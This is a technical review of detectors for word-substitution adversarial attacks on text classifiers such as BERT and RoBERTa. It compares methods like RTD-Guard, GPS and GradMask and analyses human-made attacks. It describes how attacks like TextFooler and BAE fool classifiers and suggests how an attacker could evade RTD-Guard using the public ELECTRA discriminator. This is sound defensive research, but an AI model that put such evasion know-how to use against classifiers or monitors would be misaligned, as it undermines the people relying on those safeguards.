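Zhu and colleagues square the change in confidence to amplify large shifts, but squaring doesn't alter the ranking of texts. A threshold of 0.09 on the square is the same as a threshold of 0.3 on the size of the change. Squaring does, however, remove the sign. If masking raises the model's confidence from 0.55 to 0.90, the score is 0.12 and RTD-Guard flags the text, although a rise in confidence is poor evidence of an attack. FGWS avoids this kind of false alarm because it counts only falls in confidence.

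RTD-Guard uses the discriminator's probabilities only to rank the tokens. It masks the top five even if none has a high probability of having been replaced. Like FGWS and WDR, it then decides whether to flag the text based on how the target model's output changes.

### Do importance rankings mislead a defender?

RTD-Guard's last three steps follow those of an earlier detector, GradMask, which chooses the words to hide in a different way. Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, rank words by gradient. For each word vector eₜ they calculate

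gₜ = ∇L(x, c), taken with respect to eₜ

where L is the model's training loss for the label c that it currently predicts. The length of gₜ measures how strongly a small shift in that word's vector would affect the prediction. GradMask masks the highest-ranking words, usually between one and three, and squares the change in confidence. It needs white-box access to calculate the gradients.

Moon and colleagues wanted a detector that doesn't depend on rare words, partly because they found that attacks limited to frequent words could still succeed. Their detector, GradMask, had an AUC of 0.95 against BAE on IMDb with RoBERTa, compared with 0.67 for FGWS. It was weaker on short texts. When set to catch 95% of BAE attacks on SST-2, it also flagged 61.7% of the clean sentences.

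Zhu and colleagues argue that such rankings mislead a defender. The attacker ranked the words by their influence on the true label, but the defender sees only the wrong label that the attack produced. A ranking based on the wrong label will differ from the attacker's, and they conclude that this "severely degrades" detection.

A defender doesn't need to reproduce the attacker's ranking, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In the film review from Mosca and colleagues' paper, the attacker started from "negative" and would have ranked "worst" highly. The defender sees "positive" and looks for the words that support it, which leads to "tough", the word the attacker put in. Moon and colleagues deliberately base their gradients on the predicted label, and in one of their examples the two altered words ranked among the top three.

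Later in the paper, Zhu and colleagues accept that gradients point to the attacker's words in attacked texts. The problem, they say, is with clean texts, where the most influential words are the ones that carry the meaning. Masking "superb" in a favourable review can change the predicted label and trigger a false alarm. ELECTRA tends to pick names, rare terms and connecting words in clean text, so masking those words is less likely to cause a false alarm.

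Experiments support this second version of the argument. When Zhu and colleagues masked more words per text, GradMask's F1 fell notably, mainly because it wrongly flagged more of the clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed level or improved. GradMask worked best with one masked word in most tests and with two against TF-adj.

Gradients can still help narrow the search. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use them to decide which words MLMD should skip. They report that the shortened version detects attacks at least as well as the full one. MLMD replaces each hidden word with a likely one, which may reduce the damage that hiding an important word does to clean text.

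### Seven detectors on the same attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors on attacks against BERT from the 2022 collection by Yoo and colleagues. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate.

| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | Plain Gaussian | FGWS | RDE | WDR | GradMask | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5% | 78.3% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
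| AG News | PWWS | 66.2% | 71.6% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 94.2% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| AG News | BAE | 23.0% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| AG News | TF-adj | 31.4% | 73.5% | 64.1% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 43.9% | 86.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 33.3% | 75.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 98.1% |
| IMDb | BAE | 23.7% | 82.1% | 62.1% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
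| IMDb | TF-adj | 24.6% | 91.9% | 72.6% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 39.8% | 33.8% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 37.6% | 41.2% | 88.9% | 83.8% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Yelp | BAE | 17.8% | 41.2% | 62.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 13.9% | 27.8% | 79.7% | 92.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The RTD-Guard paper reports that its method had the best scores in 11 of the 12 settings, which is correct if the tie on Yelp with TF-adj is included. The exception is TF-adj on IMDb, where RDE and WDR both did better.

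RTD-Guard's most useful results are against BAE, because it detects BAE as well as it detects the other attacks. It caught at least 98% of BAE attacks on every dataset, while FGWS caught no more than 65%.

RTD-Guard's average lead over WDR, the second-best detector, is only 2.5 percentage points. If one text in a hundred is an attack, RTD-Guard would catch one more attack than WDR in every 4,000 texts, and at these settings each detector would also flag about 400 clean texts. A lower false positive rate would help most defenders much more, but the published results don't include the share of attacks RTD-Guard catches when that rate is 1% or 5%.

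RTD-Guard's lead over RDE depends on whose RDE figures one uses. On Yelp, Yoo and colleagues reported that RDE caught 92.7% of PWWS attacks and 97.1% of BAE attacks, while Zhu and colleagues got 83.8% and 90.4%. With Yoo and colleagues' figures for all 12 settings, RTD-Guard's average lead shrinks from about six points to three, but it still catches more attacks than RDE in the same 11 settings.

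RTD-Guard also works with smaller versions of ELECTRA. The largest version has 335 million parameters (adjustable numbers), about three times as many as the BERT classifier it protects, and caught 98.4% of attacks on average. The base version, with 110 million, caught 98.1%, and the small version, with 14 million, caught 95.7%. The small version's result is close to WDR's average of 95.8%, and it needed far fewer queries than WDR.

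### F1 and the true positive rate use different thresholds

RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler attacks on AG News. On a balanced test with a 10% false positive rate, that would give an F1 of 94.0, but Zhu and colleagues report 94.9. The highest possible F1 under these conditions is 95.2, yet they report scores as high as 97.7, for the small version of ELECTRA against TF-adj on Yelp.

The figures for perplexity, the plain Gaussian, FGWS and RDE mostly fit a 10% false positive rate, but several of those for WDR and GradMask don't. RTD-Guard's F1 therefore probably comes from a separate threshold, perhaps the fixed value of 0.09. For an F1 of 94.9 on a balanced test, that threshold would have to produce a false positive rate of about 8% or less, but Zhu and colleagues don't report the rate.

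Some detectors' F1 scores thus reflect a 10% false positive rate, while others seem to reflect a more favourable one. The difference is usually about a point, as large as some of RTD-Guard's leads. It is fairer to compare the shares of attacks caught, which are all measured at the same false positive rate.

Zhu and colleagues say they chose the threshold of 0.09 on validation data, but they don't say whether those data included attacked texts. If so, RTD-Guard used some prior knowledge of attacks. A defender can avoid this problem by running the detector on clean texts alone and choosing the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them.

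### Run times

Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 AG News texts, which the target model alone classified in 8.9 seconds.

| Detector | Runs of the target model per text | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 2 | 35.3 s |
| Plain Gaussian | 1 | 40.6 s |
| RDE | 1 | 63.9 s |
| FGWS | 2 | 78.3 s |
| Perplexity | 0 | 123.1 s |
| GradMask | 2, plus gradients | 168.3 s |
| WDR | about 44 | 384.1 s |

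RTD-Guard takes four times as long as the target model alone, though its paper describes the time as only marginally longer. The total is about 14 milliseconds per text, which is too short to matter for most services. The two runs of the target model take half of that time, and ELECTRA takes most of the rest. Using the small version of ELECTRA would save only 6.5 seconds across all the texts timed.

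The speed ranking of the other detectors probably reflects their code as much as their methods. GradMask needs two runs of the target model and one gradient calculation, which takes about as long as one or two more runs. That should take roughly 27 to 36 seconds in total, but GradMask took 168. The plain Gaussian runs the model once and does a little arithmetic, yet it took more than four times as long as the model alone. With equally efficient code, both might be as fast as RTD-Guard or faster. WDR's disadvantage comes more from its method, because the number of queries it makes grows with the length of the text.

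### How much does finding the right words matter?

Zhu and colleagues tested three alternatives to masking the suspect tokens on AG News: replacing them with an "unknown" marker, deleting them, and filling the gaps with a language model's predictions. All three worked nearly as well as masking. Deletion caught between 96.2% and 97.6% of adversarial texts, depending on the attack method. Deletion is useful in practice because a defender who rents access to an unfamiliar classifier may not know whether it recognises a mask marker, but can always delete a word.

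RTD-Guard concludes that detection depends mainly on locating the altered words accurately. But every variant it tested masked words that ELECTRA had chosen. None masked five words at random, so the test can't show how well detection would work with a worse choice. The closest comparison is Yin and colleagues' score, which uses 100 randomly masked copies of each text. Against TextFooler on AG News, that score had an AUC of 0.983, and RTD-Guard's had 0.984. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that ELECTRA's main contribution may be to reduce the number of queries from a hundred to two.

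ELECTRA also doesn't need to find every altered word. In an item about an Olympic cycling race, an attack replaced 11 words, and the classifier changed its label from "Sports" to "Sci/Tech" with 63% confidence. RTD-Guard masked tokens from only five of those words, leaving oddities such as "gold decorating" in place, and the classifier labeled the item "Sports" again with 98% confidence. An attack that kept replacing words after the label changed might still work with five of them masked.

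### Short texts, other models and informed attackers

Masking five tokens removes about 3% of a typical IMDb review and 11% of an AG News item. On SST-2, where the median sentence has 16 words, it would remove almost a third, and clean sentences could easily lose the words that justify their label. Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on SST-2, and including it would probably have lowered the detector's average. Fewer masks might suit short texts better.

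Zhu and colleagues write that RTD-Guard generalises well across attacks and models, but they tested it on only one target model, BERT, and four well-known public attacks.

The test texts may also be unrepresentative. Zhu and colleagues list BERT's accuracy on IMDb as 99.0%, while Yoo and colleagues give 91.9% for a BERT classifier from the same library. The higher figure may describe only the texts selected for the test. If so, the clean half contained unusually few reviews that BERT misclassifies, and such reviews often cause false alarms in any detector that measures the model's reaction.

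ELECTRA's discriminator is public, so an attacker could easily run it on each candidate text and reject any substitute that ranks among the five most suspicious tokens. This would leave fewer substitutes and might make many attacks fail. Zhu and colleagues did not test this strategy, although Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against attackers who knew how it worked.

RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained in the language of the text. Clark and colleagues trained ELECTRA on English only, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail on other languages or on text that mixes languages.

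## Masking important words and measuring the change in the embedding

WDR and RTD-Guard hide words and measure how the target model's output changes. Guided perturbation sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, also hides words but measures how far the text's internal representation moves. On average, the representations of attacked texts move almost twice as far as those of clean ones. A detector trained on this signal works well on most attacks it wasn't trained on, but one trained on misspellings does poorly on BERT-Attack.

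### The procedure

1. GPS runs the target model on a text T and averages the vectors that the last layer produces for its tokens. The result, e(T), is the text's embedding.
2. It ranks the words by importance. The best of the ranking methods uses gradients: αₖ = Σ ‖∇ℓ(T)‖, where ℓ is the model's loss for the label it predicts. The gradient is taken with respect to each token's vector, and the sum runs over the tokens that make up word k.
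3. It masks the 20 highest-ranked words one at a time, putting each word back before masking the next. If eₖ is the embedding with word k masked, the word's sensitivity is the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

   sₖ = 1 − (e(T) · eₖ) / (‖e(T)‖ ‖eₖ‖)

4. It lists the importance and sensitivity of every word in the order of the text, with zeros for words it did not mask. A small recurrent network (a BiLSTM, which reads the list in both directions) then classifies the text as clean or attacked.

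GradMask masks all its chosen words at once, and Zhu and colleagues found that this caused more false alarms as the number of words grew. GPS masks one word at a time, so it can examine twenty words without losing the meaning of a clean review.

*Assessing Representation Stability for Transformer Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), a longer version of the GPS paper, gives an example in which an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". In the attacked sentence, masking "terrible" moves the embedding by 0.028, compared with 0.010 for "film" and 0.012 for "severely". Masking "awful" in the original moves it by 0.014. The values for "awful" and "terrible" equal the averages for clean and attacked texts, respectively, across all the experiments, so the example may be illustrative rather than measured.

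With 20 masked words, GPS needs 21 runs of the target model and one gradient calculation. Masking five words cuts the number of runs to six and, according to Tuck and Verma, keeps over 98% of the performance with 50 masked words. WDR needs about 216 runs for an average IMDb review.

### Attacked texts move almost twice as far

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on 18 combinations of dataset (IMDb, AG News and Yelp), target model (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and attack (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug). They also compared four ways of choosing the words to mask, including attention rollout, which follows the weights that each layer of the model gives to the tokens, and Grad-SAM, which multiplies such weights by their gradients.

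| Choice of words | Mean distance, clean | Mean distance, attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

(Each ratio is the average of the ratios from the 18 combinations.)

The average ratio is 1.89, but in about one experiment in nine, masking did not move the attacked texts further than the clean ones.

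These averages cover every masked word, altered or not, so they don't establish the GPS paper's claim that altered words are disproportionately sensitive compared with naturally important words. Masking random words gives almost the same ratio as masking words chosen by gradient, so the result is better evidence that attacked texts are fragile as a whole. WDR also detects this fragility.

Tuck and Verma attribute the instability to attacked texts lying close to the decision boundary. They expected the instability to appear in the embedding as well as in the classification.

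### Why the choice of words still matters

Although the ratio hardly depends on which words GPS masks, its accuracy does. These are averages over the three datasets and two target models:

| Choice of words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| Attention rollout | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Grad-SAM | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
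| Gradients | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 88.5% |

The recurrent network receives a separate value for each word, so it can use patterns that are lost in an average. Twenty distances with a mean of 0.028 might all be similar, or a few might be much larger than the rest. If the large distances tend to come from altered words, GPS can measure them only if it masks those words.

However, the random version also gives every chosen word an importance of 1, so its network gets no information about the size of the gradients. Some of the 11-point gap between random and gradient-based selection may come from that missing information rather than from masking the wrong words. A fairer control would mask random words but still supply their gradients.

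To measure how well each method finds the altered words, Tuck and Verma use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to altered words ranked near the top. An altered word in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest possible total. If a text's two altered words rank first and third, the score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.92.

They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and detection accuracy:

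| Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.66 |
| TextFooler | 0.52 |
| DeepWordBug | -0.10 |
| AG News | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 0.72 |
| IMDb | 0.26 |
| All | 0.37 |

The figures for DeepWordBug and IMDb are not statistically significant. Tuck and Verma conclude that detecting misspellings depends on a different mechanism, and suggest that the length or complexity of IMDb reviews explains the weak correlation there.

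A simpler explanation is that each correlation mixes easy and hard tests. On IMDb, GPS detects DeepWordBug with at least 93% accuracy even when it masks random words, but it never exceeds 84.5% against BERT-Attack. The choice of attack therefore affects accuracy more than the ranking does. The DeepWordBug figure has a similar problem, because IMDb has the highest detection accuracy but generally low ranking scores due to its long texts. Gradient ranking beat random selection in all 18 combinations, including the six with misspellings and the six on IMDb.

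Detection can improve without better ranking, though. The longer version also tests integrated gradients, a slower method that averages gradients over several steps. Against TextFooler on AG News with RoBERTa, going from 10 steps to 100 raised the detector's AUC from 0.878 to 0.915, while NDCG barely changed (0.640 to 0.645). The extra steps may have made the importance values more informative without changing the words' ranking much. Even with 100 steps, accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 88.7% for ordinary gradients.

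### TextShield and sharpness-based detection

Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two other white-box detectors. The first, TextShield, combines four LSTMs, each of which reads a different measure of the words' importance. Shen and colleagues use these measures:

- Vanilla gradients measure how fast the model's output changes as a word's vector shifts.
- Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative signals.
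- Layerwise relevance propagation traces the output back through the network, with a weight for each connection.
- Integrated gradients accumulate the effect as the word's vector grows from zero to its full value.

TextShield's F1 ranged from 89.9 to 97.5 against attacks on BERT that replace words. It was about 85 against an attack that replaces letters with similar-looking ones, and 77 to 81 against attacks that alter whole sentences.

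TextShield also tries to repair the texts it flags by replacing the most influential words with common synonyms. On IMDb, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 28.0% to 86.5%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy after repair was only 63.0% to 64.5% on three datasets, even though Shen and colleagues added BERT-Attack texts to the training data.

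The second detector comes from Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*. It searches for the small shift in a text's word vectors that most increases the model's loss:

S(x) = max ℓ(x′, y*), over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here x stands for the text's word vectors, y* is the label the model predicts, and ℓ is the loss for that label, which is high when the model gives the label a low probability. Suppose a small shift in x lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.97 for a clean text, and from 0.60 to 0.05 for an attacked one. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03 for the clean text and from 0.51 to 3.00 for the attacked one. Zheng and colleagues describe attacked texts as lying in steep, narrow valleys of the loss, and clean texts in wide, flat ones.

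They give two reasons for the difference. First, training lowers the loss on clean texts, which generally puts them far from the decision boundary. Second, attacks stop changing a text as soon as it crosses the boundary, so adversarial texts tend to stay close to it. The detector doesn't depend on a list of substitutes, because the shifted vectors needn't correspond to real words.

The search follows the gradient for up to ten steps. With steps of a fixed size, it gets closer to the maximum for some texts than for others, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore shrink the steps as the search converges. On SST-2, this raised AUC against BERT-Attack from 0.811 to 0.954. Their printed formula for the step size takes the smaller of zero and a positive number, which would make every step zero, so it should take the larger instead.

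When set to catch 95% of BERT-Attack texts aimed at BERT, the detector wrongly flagged 4% of clean texts on AG News, 15% on IMDb and 16% on SST-2. The corresponding rates for RDE were 26%, 26% and 35%.

On Tuck and Verma's data, the three detectors had these average accuracies:

| Detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS with gradients | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 88.5% |
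| TextShield | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Sharpness | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

GPS leads overall because it is much better at detecting misspellings. On the two attacks that substitute words, it averages 86.3% and the sharpness-based detector averages 86.0%. The GPS paper's claim of more than 85% accuracy is true of the average, but GPS falls below that level in five of the six tests with BERT-Attack, and gets only 75.5% on IMDb with DeBERTa.

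TextShield's scores deserve some caution. Its official code was unavailable, so Tuck and Verma rebuilt the detector from the description in its paper.

### The transfer matrix

The next table gives each detector's F1 on the condition it was trained on ("familiar") and on a different one ("new"). The dataset tests combine all three attacks on RoBERTa. The attack tests use Yelp and IMDb together, and the model tests use all the datasets and attacks.

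| Trained on | Tested on | Familiar: GPS | Familiar: TextShield | Familiar: sharpness | New: GPS | New: TextShield | New: sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDb | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.913 | 0.878 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 0.902 | 0.822 | 0.886 | 0.855 | 0.848 | 0.765 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.915 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
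| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.886 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.852 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.774 |

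A score can drop from "familiar" to "new" simply because the new condition is harder. The loss due to transfer is the difference between the "new" score and the score of a detector trained on the condition being tested. For example, GPS scores 0.878 on IMDb when trained on Yelp and 0.902 when trained on IMDb, so the loss due to transfer is 0.024.

In the other direction, GPS loses 0.028. The sharpness-based detector loses 0.131 and 0.148, probably because the two datasets need different thresholds. This was a fairly easy test for GPS, since Yelp and IMDb both consist of long reviews with binary labels, whereas WDR's transfer tests included moving between film reviews and news.

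A GPS detector trained on DeBERTa has an F1 of 0.852 for attacks on DeBERTa and 0.880 for attacks on RoBERTa. Tuck and Verma attribute the increase to DeBERTa's larger capacity, which they think produces richer signs of attack. But a detector trained on RoBERTa itself scores 0.886 on RoBERTa, so attacks on that model may just be easier to detect.

The same comparison for attacks gives the following changes in F1:

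| Tested on | Trained on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | -0.005 | -0.013 | 0.000 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | -0.195 | -0.078 | 0.000 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | -0.029 | +0.014 | 0.000 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | -0.029 | -0.025 | 0.000 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | -0.028 | -0.032 | +0.001 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | -0.081 | -0.016 | +0.001 |

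The sharpness-based detector loses no performance because nearly the same threshold works for all three attacks. However, it scores lower on the two datasets together than on each separately, probably because it uses one threshold for both. Against TextFooler on RoBERTa, its accuracy was 88.8% on IMDb and 91.2% on Yelp, but its F1 on the two together is 0.829.

### Misspellings as training for BERT-Attack

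GPS trained on TextFooler scores 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. Little of this drop comes from poor transfer, since training on BERT-Attack itself gives only 0.844. GPS trained on DeepWordBug does transfer poorly, with its score falling from 0.943 to 0.649.

Tuck and Verma explain this by saying that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks and that transfer from weaker to stronger attacks is inherently limited. But the table they cite reports detection accuracy, so it shows only that DeepWordBug is the easiest to detect. DeepWordBug is not especially weak at fooling classifiers. In TCAB, it succeeded more often than TextFooler on IMDb reviews, although a cap on queries limited TextFooler. Shen and colleagues also found TextFooler easier to detect than two genetic attacks that they considered much weaker, and concluded that an attack's power is not positively related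 to how hard it is to detect.

A simpler explanation is that misspellings and word swaps leave different traces, and GPS's importance formula suggests one difference. GPS adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a word. A misspelled word such as "artsit" usually breaks into several tokens, so its importance score may be high partly because it has more of them. A network trained on DeepWordBug could learn to rely on those high scores and then miss an ordinary replacement word that is a single token.

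Training on DeepWordBug gives an F1 of 0.875 against TextFooler, the same as training on BERT-Attack. This account alone doesn't explain that result, since it predicts that training on DeepWordBug should fail against TextFooler too. TextFooler may be an exception because its substitutes are often rare words, which tend to break into several tokens, while BERT-Attack's are more often common words. Averaging the gradients over a word's tokens, instead of adding them, would test this.

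Tuck and Verma's explanation is more plausible if "weak" means "easy to detect". A network trained on the strong signals from DeepWordBug may set its cut-off too high for the fainter ones from BERT-Attack, with TextFooler somewhere in between. Lowering the cut-off would then recover many of the missed attacks, whereas it would mostly add false alarms if the network had learned the wrong pattern. The transfer results can't show which is the case because they give only F1 at one cut-off. AUC would help because it doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

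Under either explanation, misspellings alone are poor training data for detecting word substitutions. A detector trained on TextFooler texts, however, detects BERT-Attack texts almost as well as one trained on BERT-Attack texts.

### Access, training data and false alarms

GPS needs white-box access for both the gradients and the embeddings. Tuck and Verma suggest that a substitute model could rank the words when the target model's gradients are unavailable, but they don't test this. The defender would still need embeddings from the target model, which many classification services don't return.

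GPS also needs labelled attacks. Each detector in the main tests was trained on 5,000 texts, half of them successful attacks, so the paper's claim that GPS needs no attack-specific knowledge applies only to how it calculates its scores. The sharpness-based detector has no network to train, but Zheng and colleagues used attacked validation texts to choose its threshold and settings. RDE and RTD-Guard can work without attacked texts.

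GPS's speed depends on how many words it masks. Across the three datasets, its run time against BERT-Attack ranged from 28 to 249 seconds, compared with 51 to 86 for the sharpness-based detector and 111 to 233 for TextShield. The results don't cover failed attacks or very short texts, which are hard for other masking methods.

The accuracy figures also do not separate missed attacks from false alarms. If GPS makes both kinds of error at the same rate, its average accuracy of 88.5% means it flags 11.5% of clean texts. In a stream of 1,000 texts with ten attacks, it would catch about nine attacks and wrongly flag about 114 texts.

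## Substitutions chosen by people and by language models

Tuck and Verma write that the gradients GPS uses capture "universal adversarial signatures", and Zhu and colleagues call RTD-Guard "future-proof". Both teams tested their detectors only against published attack programs. Those programs share synonym sources and stopping rules, so a signature common to all of them may come from their design rather than from anything needed to fool a classifier. FGWS, for example, performs best against PWWS, and both use WordNet.

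There is some evidence that programs misspell words differently from people. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) checked how many of the misspelled offensive words that programs generate also occur in comments written by people. Of TextBugger's misspellings, 51.6% occurred in comments on Reddit and 7.1% in comments on news sites. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which comments the researchers searched. For word substitution, the best evidence comes from people who tried to fool a classifier by hand.

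### The crowdsourcing study

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, recruited 43 crowdworkers to attack a RoBERTa classifier of IMDb reviews. The workers first practised on easier tasks, such as changing words in a review without any restrictions. In the main task, each worker altered four reviews while trying to keep the meaning and grammar intact. They could replace words but not add or delete any.

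After each round of changes, the workers saw how the classifier's prediction had changed. The interface also coloured every word by its saliency, the measure of influence that PWWS uses. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds per review, and the main task took them an average of 111 minutes. The task produced 170 usable reviews.

The researchers then ran four attack programs on the same reviews and classifier. Other people rated the results from 1 to 5 for sentiment and for naturalness.

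| | People | FasterGenetic | TextFooler | BAE | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the classifier's label | 48.8% | 38.2% | 99.4% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Share of those that kept their sentiment | 58% | 86% | 93% | 82% | 82% |
| Words changed | 7.5% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Queries to the classifier | 10.9 | 3,558 | 515 | 293 | 140,956 |
| Loss of naturalness, in points | 0.50 | -0.16 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
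| Texts with more grammatical errors than the original | 34.7% | 37.1% | 56.5% | 92.4% | 22.4% |

(The rows for words changed, queries and naturalness cover only successful attacks that kept their sentiment. A negative loss means that raters found the altered texts more natural than the originals.)

Crowdworkers fooled the classifier with 83 of the 170 reviews. In the practice task, which had no restrictions, they had succeeded 86% of the time. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers on the main task.

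Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of reviews on which an attack both succeeded and kept the sentiment, about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. TextFooler's score is much higher here than in TCAB's ratings, partly because this study left out texts with a neutral average rating, while TCAB counted them as failures.

One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", PSO replaced it with "deepest", and BAE replaced it with "liest", which isn't a word. All four versions changed the classifier's label to positive, although raters still found them clearly negative. The raters gave the worker's version 4.3 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original.

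BERT's vocabulary includes word fragments such as "liest", which probably explain why BAE added grammatical errors to 92.4% of its texts. A spelling checker might therefore catch some BAE attacks that FGWS misses.

People's successful texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from any program's, but so few of people's texts qualified for the comparison that the study could easily have missed a real difference. FasterGenetic's texts were 0.55 standard deviations more natural than people's, with a confidence interval from 1.22 in FasterGenetic's favour to 0.12 in people's favour.

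The low query count also understates the total, because it excludes the queries that the interface needed for its colouring, about one per word. Including them would probably bring the count for a typical IMDb review close to BAE's 293.

### Which words people replace

In the 2022 follow-up, Mozes and colleagues compared the words that people and programs removed with those they inserted. They used only texts that had kept their sentiment, but included failed attempts.

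| | People | FasterGenetic | TextFooler | BAE | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop in log frequency | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Effect size of the drop | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Distance in meaning between old and new word | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Removed words that carry sentiment | 22.9% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 16.5% | 21.8% |
| Inserted words that carry sentiment | 20.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 4.3% | 20.8% |

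The words people inserted were typically a little over half as common as the words they replaced, while TextFooler's were about a twelfth as common. The effect size for people's successful attacks was only 0.1. An estimated 42% of people's substitutions would insert a word at least as common as the original, compared with 31% for BAE and 17% for TextFooler.

Some of those common words may not be synonyms. Even in reviews that kept their overall sentiment, workers changed "love" to "hate" and "best" to "worst". Opposites like these are often about equally common, so people who used only synonyms might show a larger drop in frequency. On average, though, people's replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than the replacements chosen by any program except FasterGenetic. That comparison uses word vectors and covers only the 76% of people's swaps in which both words had a vector.

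The order in which the workers replaced words had almost no correlation with the words' saliency (-0.05). Attempts that replaced more salient words tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.26 between the average saliency of the replaced words and success. The colouring may have influenced both results, so they don't show what people would do without it.

Mozes and colleagues conclude that people target sentiment words more than programs do. But for the removed words, only the difference between people and BAE is statistically significant. The contrast is clearer in the inserted words. People usually replaced a sentiment word with another sentiment word, while BAE mostly replaced it with a neutral one.

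People also tended to change words near the beginning and end of a review, as did TextFooler and PSO. BAE and FasterGenetic spread their changes evenly. Position seems to have made little difference, since people's changes moved the classifier's confidence by similar amounts wherever they appeared in the text.

### What this implies for detectors

FGWS will probably do badly on human substitutions, since people insert common words even more often than BAE does. Its synonym lookup also won't recover "love" when a worker has changed it to "hate".

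RTD-Guard may also have difficulty, because it looks for words that don't fit their context, and "one of the simplest movies" is as ordinary a phrase as "one of the dullest movies". Its high scores against BAE are only partly reassuring, because word fragments such as "liest" may have made some of those attacks easy to spot.

Detectors that measure the classifier's reaction are more likely to detect substitutions made by people. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues evaluated the first version of each review that changed the label, so these texts probably lie close to the decision boundary, like those written by programs. People also changed about as many words as TextFooler, whose texts WDR, one of these detectors, detects well. A person who posts a review without checking the classifier's output has no reason to stop editing as soon as the label changes.

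A detector trained on program output can also learn to recognize traces left by the software, such as the odd spacing in some TCAB texts. Reviews edited by hand don't contain these traces.

These are predictions, since no one seems to have published a test of any detector on the human data, which have been public since 2021. The data contain at most 48 successful attacks that kept their sentiment, so if a detector caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 11 percentage points. Such a rough test would show whether FGWS fails badly, but it couldn't distinguish the performance of WDR from that of RTD-Guard. Mozes and colleagues warn that the set is probably too small for training. It also covers only film reviews and one classifier, and the workers' command of English is unknown.

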